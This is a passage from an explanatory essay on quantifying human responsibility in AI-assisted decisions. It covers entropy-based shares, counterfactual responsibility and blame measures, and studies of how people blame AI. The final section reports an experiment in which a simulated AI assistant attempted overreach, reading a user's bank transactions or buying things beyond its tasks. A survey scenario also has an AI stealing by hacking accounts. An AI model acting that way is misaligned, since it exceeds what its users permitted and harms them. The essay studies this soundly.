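An auditor can test whether a reviewer adds information about the right answer only if some right answers are known. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure that needs only the system's outputs and the final decisions. The measure is how uncertain the final action remains to someone who knows everything the system produced, and it attributes that uncertainty to the person making the decision. Douer and Meyer call the result the person's causal responsibility, meaning her causal contribution to the outcome, as distinct from her assigned duties, legal liability or moral blame.

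### From a coin to a percentage

A coin that lands heads 94% of the time has an entropy of 0.33 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin, because anyone who always guesses heads will rarely be wrong.

Reviewer A in the invented benefits office grants half of her claims and denies half, so before the recommendation is known, her decision has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a fair coin toss. She agrees with 94% of recommendations, so once the recommendation is known, 0.33 bits remain. Her share is 0.33 / 1, or 33%.

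In general, let *Z* be the action taken and *Y* everything the system produced. The formula is

human share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

where the vertical bar means "once *Y* is known". The share is 0 if the system's outputs completely determine the action, and 1 if the action is statistically independent of them.

When the system gives a yes/no recommendation and the person has the final say, the action is simply the person's choice, *X*, and the formula becomes

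human share = [*H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*)

*H*(*X*,*Y*) is the uncertainty about the recommendation and the decision together. In A's case there are four combinations. She grants 470 claims that the system would grant, denies 470 that it would deny, and overrides 30 recommendations of each kind. The joint entropy is 1.33 bits, and subtracting 1 bit for the recommendation leaves 0.33 bits.

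One version of a follow-up paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), misprints the numerator as *H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*X*). This makes no difference for A, because she grants as many claims as the system recommends granting, but it would lower the predicted share in the paper's second experiment from 73% to 48%. The correct formula gives 73%, so the misprint seems not to have affected the paper's results.

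A changed only 60 of 1,000 decisions, yet her share is 33%, because entropy rises steeply when overrides are rare. In an office that grants and denies equally often, an override rate of 1% gives a share of 8%, and a rate of 11% gives a share of 50%. An official who hears that "half the responsibility is human" could easily think people overrode the AI far more often than they did.

The share also depends on which of the system's outputs the auditor includes in *Y*. Suppose the system displays a confidence score, and a reviewer overrides the 60 recommendations with the lowest scores. If the auditor includes only the recommendations, this reviewer has the same 33% share as A. If the auditor also includes the scores, the share falls to zero, because the recommendations and scores together predict every decision.

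### What the theory predicts

Douer and Meyer distinguish a theoretical share from a measured one. The theoretical share is that of an ideal user, who knows how accurate the system is and combines its output with her own evidence in the best possible way. The measured share comes from what people actually do.

To calculate theoretical shares, Douer and Meyer take the example of a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and leaves an operator to decide whether to fire. They assume that the operator and the system observe different, uncorrelated features of each object. Each has a sensitivity, the *d*′ of signal detection theory, which here measures how well they can tell targets from non-targets. If both also agree on how bad each kind of mistake is, the share depends mainly on the ratio of the two sensitivities:

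| System's sensitivity compared with the person's | Theoretical human share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Nearly 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, both high | 40–60% |
| More than double | Below 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

As the system improves, an ideal operator has less reason to depart from its classification. She keeps a larger share of the decision when she and the system are equally poor than when they are equally good, because a poor system's classification gives her little reason to change her mind.

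The human share rises again if the person and the system's designers weigh errors differently. Suppose the designers want above all to avoid missing a target, so they set the system to raise an alarm at the slightest sign of one. Many of its alarms will be false, and an operator who worries more about hitting civilians will have to judge most of them for herself. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, the system is three times as sensitive as the person. The human share is below 10% when their thresholds are similar, but rises to 40–50% when one threshold is more than ten times the other.

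Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not ensure that the human contributes much. They also find that the human share can be the same whether the operator must authorise each shot or can only stop it, because she has the same information either way. This result does not account for time and effort, which can matter a great deal in practice, as they did for the Polish job-centre clerks.

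### Students sorting factory items

Douer and Meyer tested whether people behave as the theory predicts by having 60 students at Tel Aviv University play quality-control workers. Each item appeared as a rectangle on a screen. Defective items tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped, so students couldn't be sure from length alone whether an item was defective. An automated system also classified each item, and a small square turned red for defective or green for intact. The student then accepted or rejected the item and learned at once whether the answer was correct.

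Four in ten items were defective. Students gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one. Half the students saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart, which set their sensitivity at 1, and the other half saw easier ones, which set it at 2.3. Every student worked with two systems. One had a sensitivity of 1 and classified 69% of items correctly, and the other had a sensitivity of 2.3 and classified 87% correctly. Students judged 100 items with each system, the first 50 mainly for practice.

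| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Theoretical share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |

The theory correctly predicted that students would have a smaller share with the more accurate system, and that more accurate students would have a larger share than less accurate ones. It was badly wrong about the less accurate students using the more accurate system, who went against the system's advice far more often than an ideal user would have.

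Those departures made the students' decisions worse. Their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, while the system's alone was 2.3, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the coloured square. Douer and Meyer attribute this to students overestimating their own ability. A manager who saw only the measured share of 46% might have welcomed it as a sign of healthy human involvement, though an ideal user would have avoided most of it.

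A second experiment tested the prediction about differences in how errors are weighed. Thirty students, all with a sensitivity of 1, used two systems with a sensitivity of 2.3. The first had the same threshold as in the first experiment. The second caught 99.6% of defective items but also gave a red light to 65% of intact ones, so a red light meant only a 51% chance of a defect. The theoretical human share was 12% with the first system and 73% with the second, and the measured shares were 43% and 85%. As the theory predicts, the students' share was much larger when the system's alarms were unreliable. The large gap between the theoretical and measured shares appeared again with the first system.

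Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the theoretical and measured averages have a correlation of 0.98. The theory therefore ranks the conditions well, but its predicted levels can still be far off, as the gap between 12% and 46% shows. The task was also simpler than most office work, the students received immediate feedback, and most of them studied engineering, so a benefits office shouldn't expect its reviewers' shares to match the theory as closely as most of these did.

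### False alarms at a dairy

The theoretical share can be zero even for an employee with full authority to act. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, calculated it for an Israeli cheese factory with 30 milk containers. When a sensor reports that a container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, one of the sensors fails and reports that a container still holding milk is empty. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

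Each container produces nearly five genuine alerts a day, so only about one alert in 4,000 is false. Operators estimated that, by remembering when they last filled a container, they could tell correctly 90% of the time whether it was empty. But false alerts are so rare that when an operator thinks there is still milk inside after an alert, the chance he is right is only about 0.2%.

He could leave the control room and look, which takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the container turns out to be empty. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average. When he suspects a false alert, the expected costs are therefore

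checking: 0.99775 × 750 = 748 shekels

flushing: 0.00225 × 5,040 = 11 shekels

An ideal operator always flushes, so the alert fully determines his action, and both *H*(*X* | *Y*) and his share are zero. This calculation describes what he should do, and Douer and colleagues did not measure what the factory's operators actually did.

Douer and colleagues asked five employees, each with a different job, to judge an imaginary operator who had flushed a full container during a busy shift and lost 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator thought the imaginary operator had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held him fully responsible, and the chief financial officer and quality manager gave similar ratings. They call these answers anecdotal, but Douer and colleagues think managers may unfairly blame operators who were right to trust a reliable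 system.

In the imaginary case, the supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and the managers said that the operator should have consulted him. The calculation that gave zero doesn't include that option, so their argument was better than it appears from the result. If a call could settle the matter for less than 11 shekels, it would be worth making whenever the operator had doubts.

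Adding the call would hardly change the operator's share, however. If calls prevented nine out of ten mistaken flushes, he would still follow more than 4,400 alerts for each one he rejected, so his share would remain close to zero. The measure does not weight decisions by how much they matter, so an employee whose rare interventions prevent most of the losses can still have a share close to zero.

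### The four reviewers

In the invented office, every reviewer grants half the claims, so *H*(*Z*) is always 1 bit and the share depends only on the override rate. The final column shows what the share would be if the office replaced the system's recommendations with random ones, as in the experiment described earlier, and reviewers treated them the same way.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Human share | Human share with random recommendations |
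|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| B | 6% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| C | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| D | 26% | 0.83 | 1 |

A and B have the same share in ordinary work, although A's overrides catch half of the system's errors and B's are random. D has by far the largest share and the lowest accuracy.

D also ignores the AI completely, yet his share is 0.83 rather than 1. He and the system both tend to be right, so his decisions are partly predictable from recommendations he never considered. The measure attributes this overlap to the system. A reviewer who independently reached the system's answer on every claim would get a share of zero, as C does.

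The same thing happens with real data. From the published counts for cash bail in the Dane County trial, the formula gives the judge a share of 83% when she saw the risk tool's recommendation and 91% when she didn't. The recommendation had no effect on her when she didn't see it, so the nine points missing from 100% reflect agreement, not influence. The fall from 91% to 83% is a better guide to the tool's effect than either figure alone.

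Random recommendations remove this overlap because they are unrelated to the facts. D's share then rises to 1. A's rises to 0.82 because half the recommendations are now wrong and she catches many of them. But a reviewer who overrode a quarter of recommendations at random would get almost the same score as A, so even this version can't be used to identify good judgment.

The calculation also assumes that each reviewer's behaviour stays the same over time. Suppose a reviewer overrides 12% of recommendations in the first half of the year and none in the second. Her shares are 0.53 and 0, an average of 0.26, but an auditor who pooled the whole year would calculate 0.33. Pooling several reviewers can exaggerate the share in the same way. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) apply the ratio to records of past behaviour and suggest limiting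 it to periods when conditions were stable. They also propose separate measures for a single past event.

### Judgment and noise

In the original model, anything the system's outputs don't explain comes from the person. This includes her expertise, but also her moods, typing mistakes and random guesses. A reviewer who ignored every file and tossed a coin for each claim would have a share of 1, the highest possible. A reviewer who reversed every recommendation would have a share of 0, because her decisions would be completely predictable from the recommendations.

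A different entropy measure treats noise in the opposite way. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024) measures how much a person's input helps to predict an AI-generated text. If the text contains 100 bits of information on its own and 60 bits once the person's input is known, the human contribution is 40%. Any randomness in the AI's writing counts towards the machine's share. Applying this to reviewers would require a record of the evidence and reasons they used, which a decision log rarely contains.

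Douer and Meyer can reply that they never meant the share to measure the quality of decisions. They say their model describes how people are involved and does not recommend or criticise any way of involving them. A careless reviewer who reverses correct recommendations at random causes the resulting errors, so it makes sense to give her some causal responsibility. The measure can also show a gap between a person's duties and her contribution. Douer and Meyer give the example of a weapons operator who sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise firing whenever a light comes on. He formally has the final say, but he contributes nothing to the choice of targets because he has no information of his own.

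The objection about noise also applies much less to the theoretical share. An ideal user overrides a recommendation only when her own evidence justifies it, so none of her share comes from carelessness or overconfidence. Comparing the measured share with the theoretical one can therefore show when someone intervenes too much. B can't tell which recommendations are wrong, so an ideal user in his position would always follow the system and have a share of zero, while B's measured share is 0.33. If D can't tell which of his disagreements are correct, an ideal user in his position would also have a share of zero, while D's measured share is 0.83.

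A match between the two shares would not prove that the reviewer had judged well, because a reviewer could override the right number of recommendations but choose the wrong ones. To calculate the theoretical share, an auditor also has to know how accurate the reviewer and the system are, so she needs the right answers for at least a sample of cases. She doesn't need those answers to calculate the measured share.

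## Attributing responsibility for a single decision

Suppose the invented office's system wrongly recommends denying a claim, a reviewer approves the denial, and the claimant asks who caused it. The entropy share can't answer this because, as Douer and Meyer point out, one event gives only one value of each variable, which isn't enough to calculate an entropy. Methods for single events are instead based on what would have happened to this claim if the system or the reviewer had acted differently.

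### Would the office have denied the claim anyway?

The investigator starts with a structural causal model, which gives an equation for how each variable depends on the others. Here the variables are the recommendation, the reviewer's verdict and the outcome. To test the verdict, the investigator changes it from "deny" to "grant", leaves the other equations alone and works out the new outcome. If the office would then have paid the claim, the verdict passes the but-for test, because the denial would not have happened without it.

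The test breaks down when several acts would each have been enough. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, take an election that a candidate wins 11–0. Changing any one vote would have made no difference, so by the but-for test no vote caused the victory. Their solution is to measure how close each vote came to being decisive:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the act decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch before one vote could decide the result, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, *k* is 0 and each winning voter scores 1. An act that could not have become decisive scores 0.

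A hypothetical office denies a claim only if the system and the reviewer both favour denial. When both do, changing either verdict would lead to payment, so each scores 1. A second office denies a claim if either favours denial. When both do, changing one verdict makes no difference unless the other changes too, so *k* is 1 and each scores 1/2.

These scores are not shares of a fixed total. They add up to 2 in the first office, 1 in the second, and 6 for the six winning voters in a 6–5 election. So a reviewer with a score of 1 may have caused the denial jointly with the system.

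In most offices the reviewer sees the recommendation and then has the final say, so the model also needs an equation for how her verdict depends on it. Reviewer C copies the recommendation and Reviewer D ignores it. Suppose each of them approved the same wrong denial:

| Reviewer | Decision if the AI had recommended granting | Recommendation's score | Reviewer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Grant | 1 | 1 |
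| D | Deny | 0 | 1 |

Both reviewers score 1 because either could have paid the claim by entering a different verdict. The score reflects the power to change the outcome, and C had as much of that power as D, although C never uses it.

The recommendation's score does distinguish the two reviewers, but calculating it requires knowing what each would have done with the opposite recommendation, which the records of one claim seldom show. A reviewer's past behaviour can make one answer likely. Reviewer A follows about 99% of correct recommendations, so when she approves a wrong denial, she would almost certainly have granted the claim if the system had recommended it.

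### Dividing responsibility into shares

The only voter in a 1–0 election scores 1, and so does each winning voter in a 100–99 election. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that responsibility seems more diluted in the second case, and mention the Shapley value, a concept from game theory, as a way to distinguish the two. To calculate it, the investigator imagines the participants joining one at a time. Those who have joined do what they really did, while the others do some alternative, called the baseline. Each participant receives credit for the change in the outcome when they join, and their Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders. If the baseline is voting for the other candidate, each winning voter in the 100–99 election gets 1/100.

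In the office where both must favour denial, the natural baseline is that each favours granting. If the system joins first, the office still pays the claim. When the reviewer then joins, the office denies it, so she receives all the credit. In the reverse order the system receives all the credit, so the average is 1/2 each. In the office where either verdict is enough for denial, whoever joins first receives all the credit, and the average is again 1/2 each.

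The reviewer's value is 1/2 whether she studies the file for an hour or, like C, approves everything. If she has the final say, her value rises to 1 and the system's falls to 0, because her verdict determines the outcome regardless of the recommendation. A formal analysis can therefore assign full responsibility for a decision to someone who approved it without studying the file.

The investigator gets a different answer by treating C's habit of copying as the act and comparing it with a careful review that would have caught the error. The denial then required both the wrong recommendation and the habit, so C and the system each get 1/2. The investigator has changed the model and the baseline, but not the facts of the claim.

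Chockler and Halpern use a story about two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle, to show how much a person's degree of responsibility depends on the causal model. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle. If the model leaves out the timing, each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the model includes whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy scores 1 and Billy scores 0. Suzy's score returns to 1/2 if the investigator refuses to consider a case in which Billy throws and misses, since Billy never misses. An office could face the same problem if the system's denial closed a claim at nine o'clock and the reviewer entered her own denial at ten.

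### When the outcome depends partly on chance

Even a careful reviewer might have missed the error, so this reviewer's carelessness may only have made the wrong denial more likely. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the Shapley value to cases like this by replacing the outcome with its probability and assuming that participants who have not yet joined do whatever makes the harm least likely.

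In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow and neither brakes, so they crash. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2. For the second car, the probability was 0.6. The chance of a crash would have been 0.12 if both had braked (0.2 × 0.6), 0.6 if only the second had, and 0.2 if only the first had. Averaging over the two orders of joining gives

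first car: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64

second car: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car gets the larger share because it was better able to stop. The shares add up to 0.88, and nobody receives the remaining 0.12, which is the chance that the cars would have crashed even if both had braked.

The same calculation works for a wrong denial. Suppose the system's vendor skipped a data check that would have prevented this kind of error 80% of the time, and the reviewer approved the denial without reading the file. Their shares depend on how likely she was to catch the error if she had read it:

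| Chance that reading would have caught the error | Reviewer's share | Vendor's share | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

The reviewer did the same thing in all three rows, but her share is more than four times as large in the first as in the last. An expert who doesn't look gets a larger share than a novice who doesn't, which seems fair if the office hired the expert for her expertise. The office can also change the result by choosing a different baseline. The first row may apply if it compares the reviewer's conduct with what she could have achieved in an unhurried hour, but the last may be closer if it allows for the three minutes per file her workload permits.

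Measures for moving vehicles and robots need a baseline too. In *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that cuts across a pedestrian's path. They calculate how much smaller the pedestrian's range of collision-free movements is than it would have been if the robot had moved as social norms or traffic rules expect. A robot that makes the expected move scores 0 by definition, so whoever defines that move largely determines who is responsible.

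### What the reviewer could have known

A person can cause harm without deserving blame for it. Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as her degree of responsibility averaged over the situations she thought possible before acting. They illustrate it with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. After they all fire, the marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

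A reviewer who knows only that 10% of the system's denials are wrong has a degree of blame of 0.1 for approving a wrong one. Her degree of responsibility is 1 if the denial is wrong and 0 if it is right, and she thought there was a 10% chance that it was wrong. If the missing payslip was on page 12 of the file, and anyone who read it would have been 95% sure that the denial was wrong, her blame is 0.95 when judged by what she should have known. If the payslip was in another department's records that she had no reason to check, her blame stays at 0.1.

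Chockler and Halpern allow for both standards, since courts may care about what a person knew or what she ought to have known. They don't claim to have captured moral responsibility, which also depends on intentions and on what else the person could have done. Their fractions also don't translate directly into compensation. They note that under American tort law, one wrongdoer's liability doesn't necessarily shrink because another also caused the injury, and the victim may be able to recover the full amount from whichever of them can pay.

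Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, apply a standard of expected knowledge to the AI as well. They consider systems that decide alone when confident and flag uncertain cases for a person. An error is "inevitable" if a person working alone would also have made it, and "avoidable" otherwise. The person is responsible for inevitable errors that the system flagged. The AI and whoever designed the flagging rule are responsible for inevitable errors that the system did not flag, and for all avoidable errors.

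In one case study they used chest X-rays from a collection of 5,863 images, each labelled normal or pneumonia. A simple neural network acted as the AI, and a stronger network stood in for the doctor. The combined system made errors of three kinds:

| Error | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Inevitable, flagged | 2 | The doctor |
| Inevitable, not flagged | 83 | The AI and the designer of the flagging rule |
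| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and the designer of the flagging rule |

The doctor is therefore responsible for 2 of the 158 errors. Flagging the 83 cases in the second row would not have prevented any errors, because the simulated doctor would have got them wrong too. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI and the designer responsible for these cases, because they argue that a trustworthy system should consider whether human help might reduce the risk. This is a judgment about how systems ought to behave, so an auditor who wants to measure only causal contribution would need to leave those 83 cases out.

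In the benefits office, where a person sees every claim, the rules would also, oddly, hold a reviewer responsible for a wrong denial if she used her own judgment but excuse her if she rubber-stamped the AI's recommendation. If she would have denied the claim without the AI, the error is inevitable and flagged, so she is responsible for it. If she would have granted the claim alone but copied the recommendation, the error is avoidable, and the definition holds only the AI and the designer responsible. Qi and colleagues write in their conclusion that a person may share responsibility for an avoidable error, depending on whether the system asked for help, but their formal rule doesn't include this.

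### Information and reasonableness

Douer and Meyer propose two measures for a single past event. The first estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. It compares three estimates of the probability that, say, a transaction is fraudulent. One uses only the system's output, one uses only the person's own evidence, and the third combines both as well as possible. The human share is

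distance from combined to system-only / (distance from combined to system-only + distance from combined to human-only)

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical estimates to 1 for completely incompatible ones.

In the paper's worked example, a system reports a signal, which alone implies a 72% probability that a signal is present. The person's own observation alone implies 1%. The best combination of the two is 8%. This is much closer to the person's estimate (a distance of 0.16) than to the system's (0.58), so the human share is about 79%. The share is high even though the system is generally more accurate, because the person's evidence was unusually strong in this case.

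The second measure is how reasonable the action was, given everything the person knew:

reasonableness = *e*^(expected value of the action taken) / *e*^(expected value of the best action)

The person in the example rejects the system's report. Missing a signal loses 20 points, a false alarm loses 10, and a correct answer gains 10. With an 8% chance of a signal, rejecting the report gains 7.6 points on average, while accepting it loses 8.4. Rejection therefore has a reasonableness of 1, the maximum, even though there was a signal and the person lost 20 points.

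Judging decisions by what people knew at the time guards against hindsight. Douer and Meyer describe how the Swiss bank UBS lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its risk systems. The chief executive and the two heads of the equities business resigned. Whether it was reasonable to ignore the warning depends partly on how many earlier warnings like it had been false, and anti-fraud systems tend to produce many false warnings.

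However, the two measures can make rubber-stamping look excusable, as in Reviewer C's wrong denial. C hasn't opened the file and knows only that 10% of recommended denials are wrong. If the penalty is again five points for a wrong denial and one for a wrong grant, the expected penalty is 0.5 points for approving the denial and 0.9 for granting the claim. C contributed none of the information, yet approving the denial was perfectly reasonable.

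An investigator can also separately assess C's choice not to open the file. If reading it would catch half the wrong denials and cause no new mistakes, it would save an average of 0.25 points per recommended denial (10% × 50% × 5). Skipping the file was then the better choice only if the time needed to read it was worth more than 0.25 points.

The reasonableness score also depends on the units in which the office counts harm. If a reviewer has seen enough to put the chance of error at 30%, denying the claim has an expected harm of 1.5 points and granting it has one of 0.7, so approving the denial has a reasonableness of 0.45. If the office counted the same harms as 50 and 10 points instead of five and one, the score would be 0.0003. Changing the units doesn't change which action scores higher, so investigators can rely on that ranking but not on the size of the gap.

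### How people assign responsibility

Formulas for responsibility sometimes match ordinary judgments well. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which people judged how responsible each member of a group was for the group's result. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted their answers better than a simple but-for test. Recent experiments suggest that people judge differently when one participant is an AI.

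In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in the UK and US about an AI that stole money by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated the AI and its user on separate scales from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants thought the theft would have been about as unlikely without the user (24) as without the AI (22). A but-for analysis would therefore treat the two similarly. Yet they rated the user higher than the AI as a cause (82 against 62) and much higher for blame (87 against 47).

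Participants also rated the human as the greater cause when the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the order and a person did the hacking. But when the user asked only for money and the AI chose to steal it, they rated the AI as the greater cause, at 80 against 51. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people respond to how much autonomy each party seems to have. Norms may matter too, since the user in this version had asked for nothing wrong. Halpern's *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that accounts for what is normal, because normality is known to affect which causes people pick out.

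*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) examines office work, which is closer to approving a recommendation than hacking a bank is. Across four studies with about 1,800 responses, participants considered a two-member team that had made a harmful mistake in processing bank loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The description didn't make clear which member was at fault. Participants held the human member more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another person, by 7 to 14 points out of 100. This held even when they imagined being that human themselves.

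The Shapley value gives equal shares to people and machines that contribute equally, so it can't produce this difference. Participants in the studies may have been judging something other than contribution, such as who had the freedom and the duty to prevent the mistake. In one of the studies, the belief that AI has less autonomy statistically accounted for the effect. The scenarios were hypothetical and the studies were not preregistered, so the size of the effect in a real office is uncertain. Still, an office that asks its staff who was responsible for a wrong denial shouldn't treat the answers as a measure of how much the reviewer influenced the decision.

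The answers may also depend on who else the story mentions. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer, who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results, participants rated the user as less of a cause but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. A reviewer may therefore seem more responsible for a wrong denial if the account leaves out the people who built the system and decided how it would be used.

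## Influence exercised before the recommendation: thresholds, options and framing

Other people may have largely determined a recommendation before a reviewer sees it. A manager decides how doubtful a claim must look before the system recommends denying it, and a policy team decides which claims reach a reviewer. Measures taken at the point of approval treat the recommendation as given, so they miss this earlier influence. If a manager sets the threshold and Reviewer C approves every recommendation, the entropy share for the office is zero, even though the manager's choice determined many of the outcomes.

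The same measures can also give people credit for choices that the AI shaped. Suppose a system cuts 16 job applicants to a shortlist of four, a manager hires one of the four, and over many rounds every applicant is equally likely to be hired. A choice among 16 equally likely people has 4 bits of uncertainty, and a choice among four has 2. If an auditor counts the shortlist as part of the system's output, the manager's share is 2 of the 4 bits, or 50%. If the auditor records only the final choice, the manager seems to have made the whole decision.

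### Moving a threshold

An office has 10,000 claims, and its system gives each one a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more doubtful claims. The scores spread evenly over that range. The system has been recommending denial for scores of 0.70 or more, and a manager lowers this threshold to 0.65. The recommendation changes from "grant" to "deny" for the 5% of claims between the two values. If the decision follows the recommendation on 95% of those claims, the number of decisions that change is

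claims × share of scores between the settings × sensitivity = 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 475

The manager has changed 500 recommendations and 475 decisions, perhaps without opening a file. If the office's reviewers override 2% of all claims, they change 200 decisions, less than half as many as she did. The log would record the 475 decisions she changed as agreement with the system.

The 95% in this calculation is the counterfactual sensitivity of the decisions, which differs slightly from the agreement rate in a log. If reviewers agree with 95% of recommendations on these 500 claims both before and after the change, denials rise from 25 to 475, a net change of 450. The auditor should also estimate the sensitivity from claims near the threshold, because reviewers may question borderline recommendations more often than obvious ones.

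The auditor's answer depends even more on which settings she compares. Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.65 changes 500 recommendations, while the difference between 0.65 and 0.30 is 3,500. If nobody ever proposed 0.30, the larger number exaggerates the manager's influence. She should look for the settings people actually considered, in meeting notes, test reports and earlier versions of the software. For each one, she recomputes every recommendation from the stored scores, predicts the decisions and counts how many differ from the real ones. The figures above assume evenly spread scores, but real scores seldom are. If 12% of claims scored between 0.65 and 0.70, the same change would affect 1,200 recommendations and 1,140 decisions. An office that keeps its recommendations but deletes the scores can't do this calculation.

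The prediction assumes that reviewers would treat the new recommended denials as they treat similar ones now. They might not, because the lower threshold raises recommended denials from 3,000 to 3,500, and people can become more or less responsive as they see more warnings. An office can check by applying the new threshold to a random half of claims for a trial period. Albright's study describes a real case of this kind of influence in Kentucky, where legislators shifted bail decisions by choosing which existing risk levels would carry a recommendation of leniency.

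A threshold also puts a price on mistakes, whether or not the person who chose it thought of it that way. Suppose the score is an accurate probability that the claimant is not entitled to benefits. At the threshold *t*, denying and granting should do equal expected harm:

(1 − *t*) × harm of a wrong denial = *t* × harm of a wrong grant

A threshold of 0.70 therefore makes sense if a wrong denial is 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.3, times as bad as a wrong grant. At 0.65 the ratio is about 1.9. If the office thinks a wrong denial is five times as bad, the threshold should be 5/6, or about 0.83. In that case 0.70 was already too low, and the manager made the problem worse by lowering it to 0.65, since about a third of the 500 new recommendations to deny would be wrong. The count of 475 measures how much influence she had but does not measure whether she used it well.

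### Choosing who handles each case

People also influence decisions by choosing which cases each colleague works on. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, tested what happened when a program took over this choice at OEFA, Peru's environmental enforcement agency. OEFA's legal analysts prepare cases against firms accused of breaking environmental rules, and their team leaders normally decide who gets which case. In 2023 the agency had a large backlog and built the program to fill the analysts' lists. It solved an optimisation problem rather than using a trained model, and took into account the complexity of each case, how soon the case would lapse, and how much work each analyst could do.

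The program drew up lists for everyone. The agency then deleted the lists for a randomly chosen group of analysts, and managers assigned those cases as they saw fit. In the final sample, 39 analysts had 572 cases from their managers and 56 had 833 cases from the program. By the end of the year, analysts had completed 44.1% of the cases assigned by managers and 37.8% of those assigned by the program. After adjusting for differences between the analysts and between the cases, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimate that the program reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points. The margin of error is also about 5 points, so the true reduction could be close to zero or as large as 10 points.

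The researchers think the managers did better because they knew their staff. When managers assigned the work, experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than their colleagues to receive a complex case, compared with 3 points when the program assigned it. Nearly all of the program's shortfall seems to come from complex cases, although this result is also of borderline statistical significance. The experiment may slightly overstate how well managers usually do, because each had fewer analysts to assign than usual and could think harder about each list.

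An auditor who looked only at final decisions would have missed this, because analysts prepared the cases in both groups and there was no clear difference in the fines or in how often firms appealed. The program's lists affected which cases the agency finished in time. If the 5-point estimate is right, the agency left about 42 more of the 833 cases unfinished at the end of the year because it used those lists.

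Officials still influenced the assignments, because they set the figures for each analyst's capacity and for how long each kind of case should take. The program then generated 100 possible allocations, and OEFA used the one with the highest projected output. Influence passed from managers who knew the analysts to officials who set the program's inputs, and an account of human control at OEFA would need to include both.

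### Writing rules in advance

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, which might suggest that people exercise more control when they are asked earlier. An experiment on user-written permission rules suggests the opposite (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). People who did not work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant attempted 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks (overreach), such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

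One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. The third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

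| Group | Participants | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when the participant was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every action | 34 | 60% | 40% |
| Model reviews first | 44 | 54% | 46% |
| Writes own rules | 35 | 40% | 67% |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group separately, after random assignment had ended. The gap was 25 points in the initial randomised sample, but only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, so the 95% range runs from 10 to 40 points.

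The rules had little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which sent each action back to them for a decision when it came up. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 on the spot, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15.

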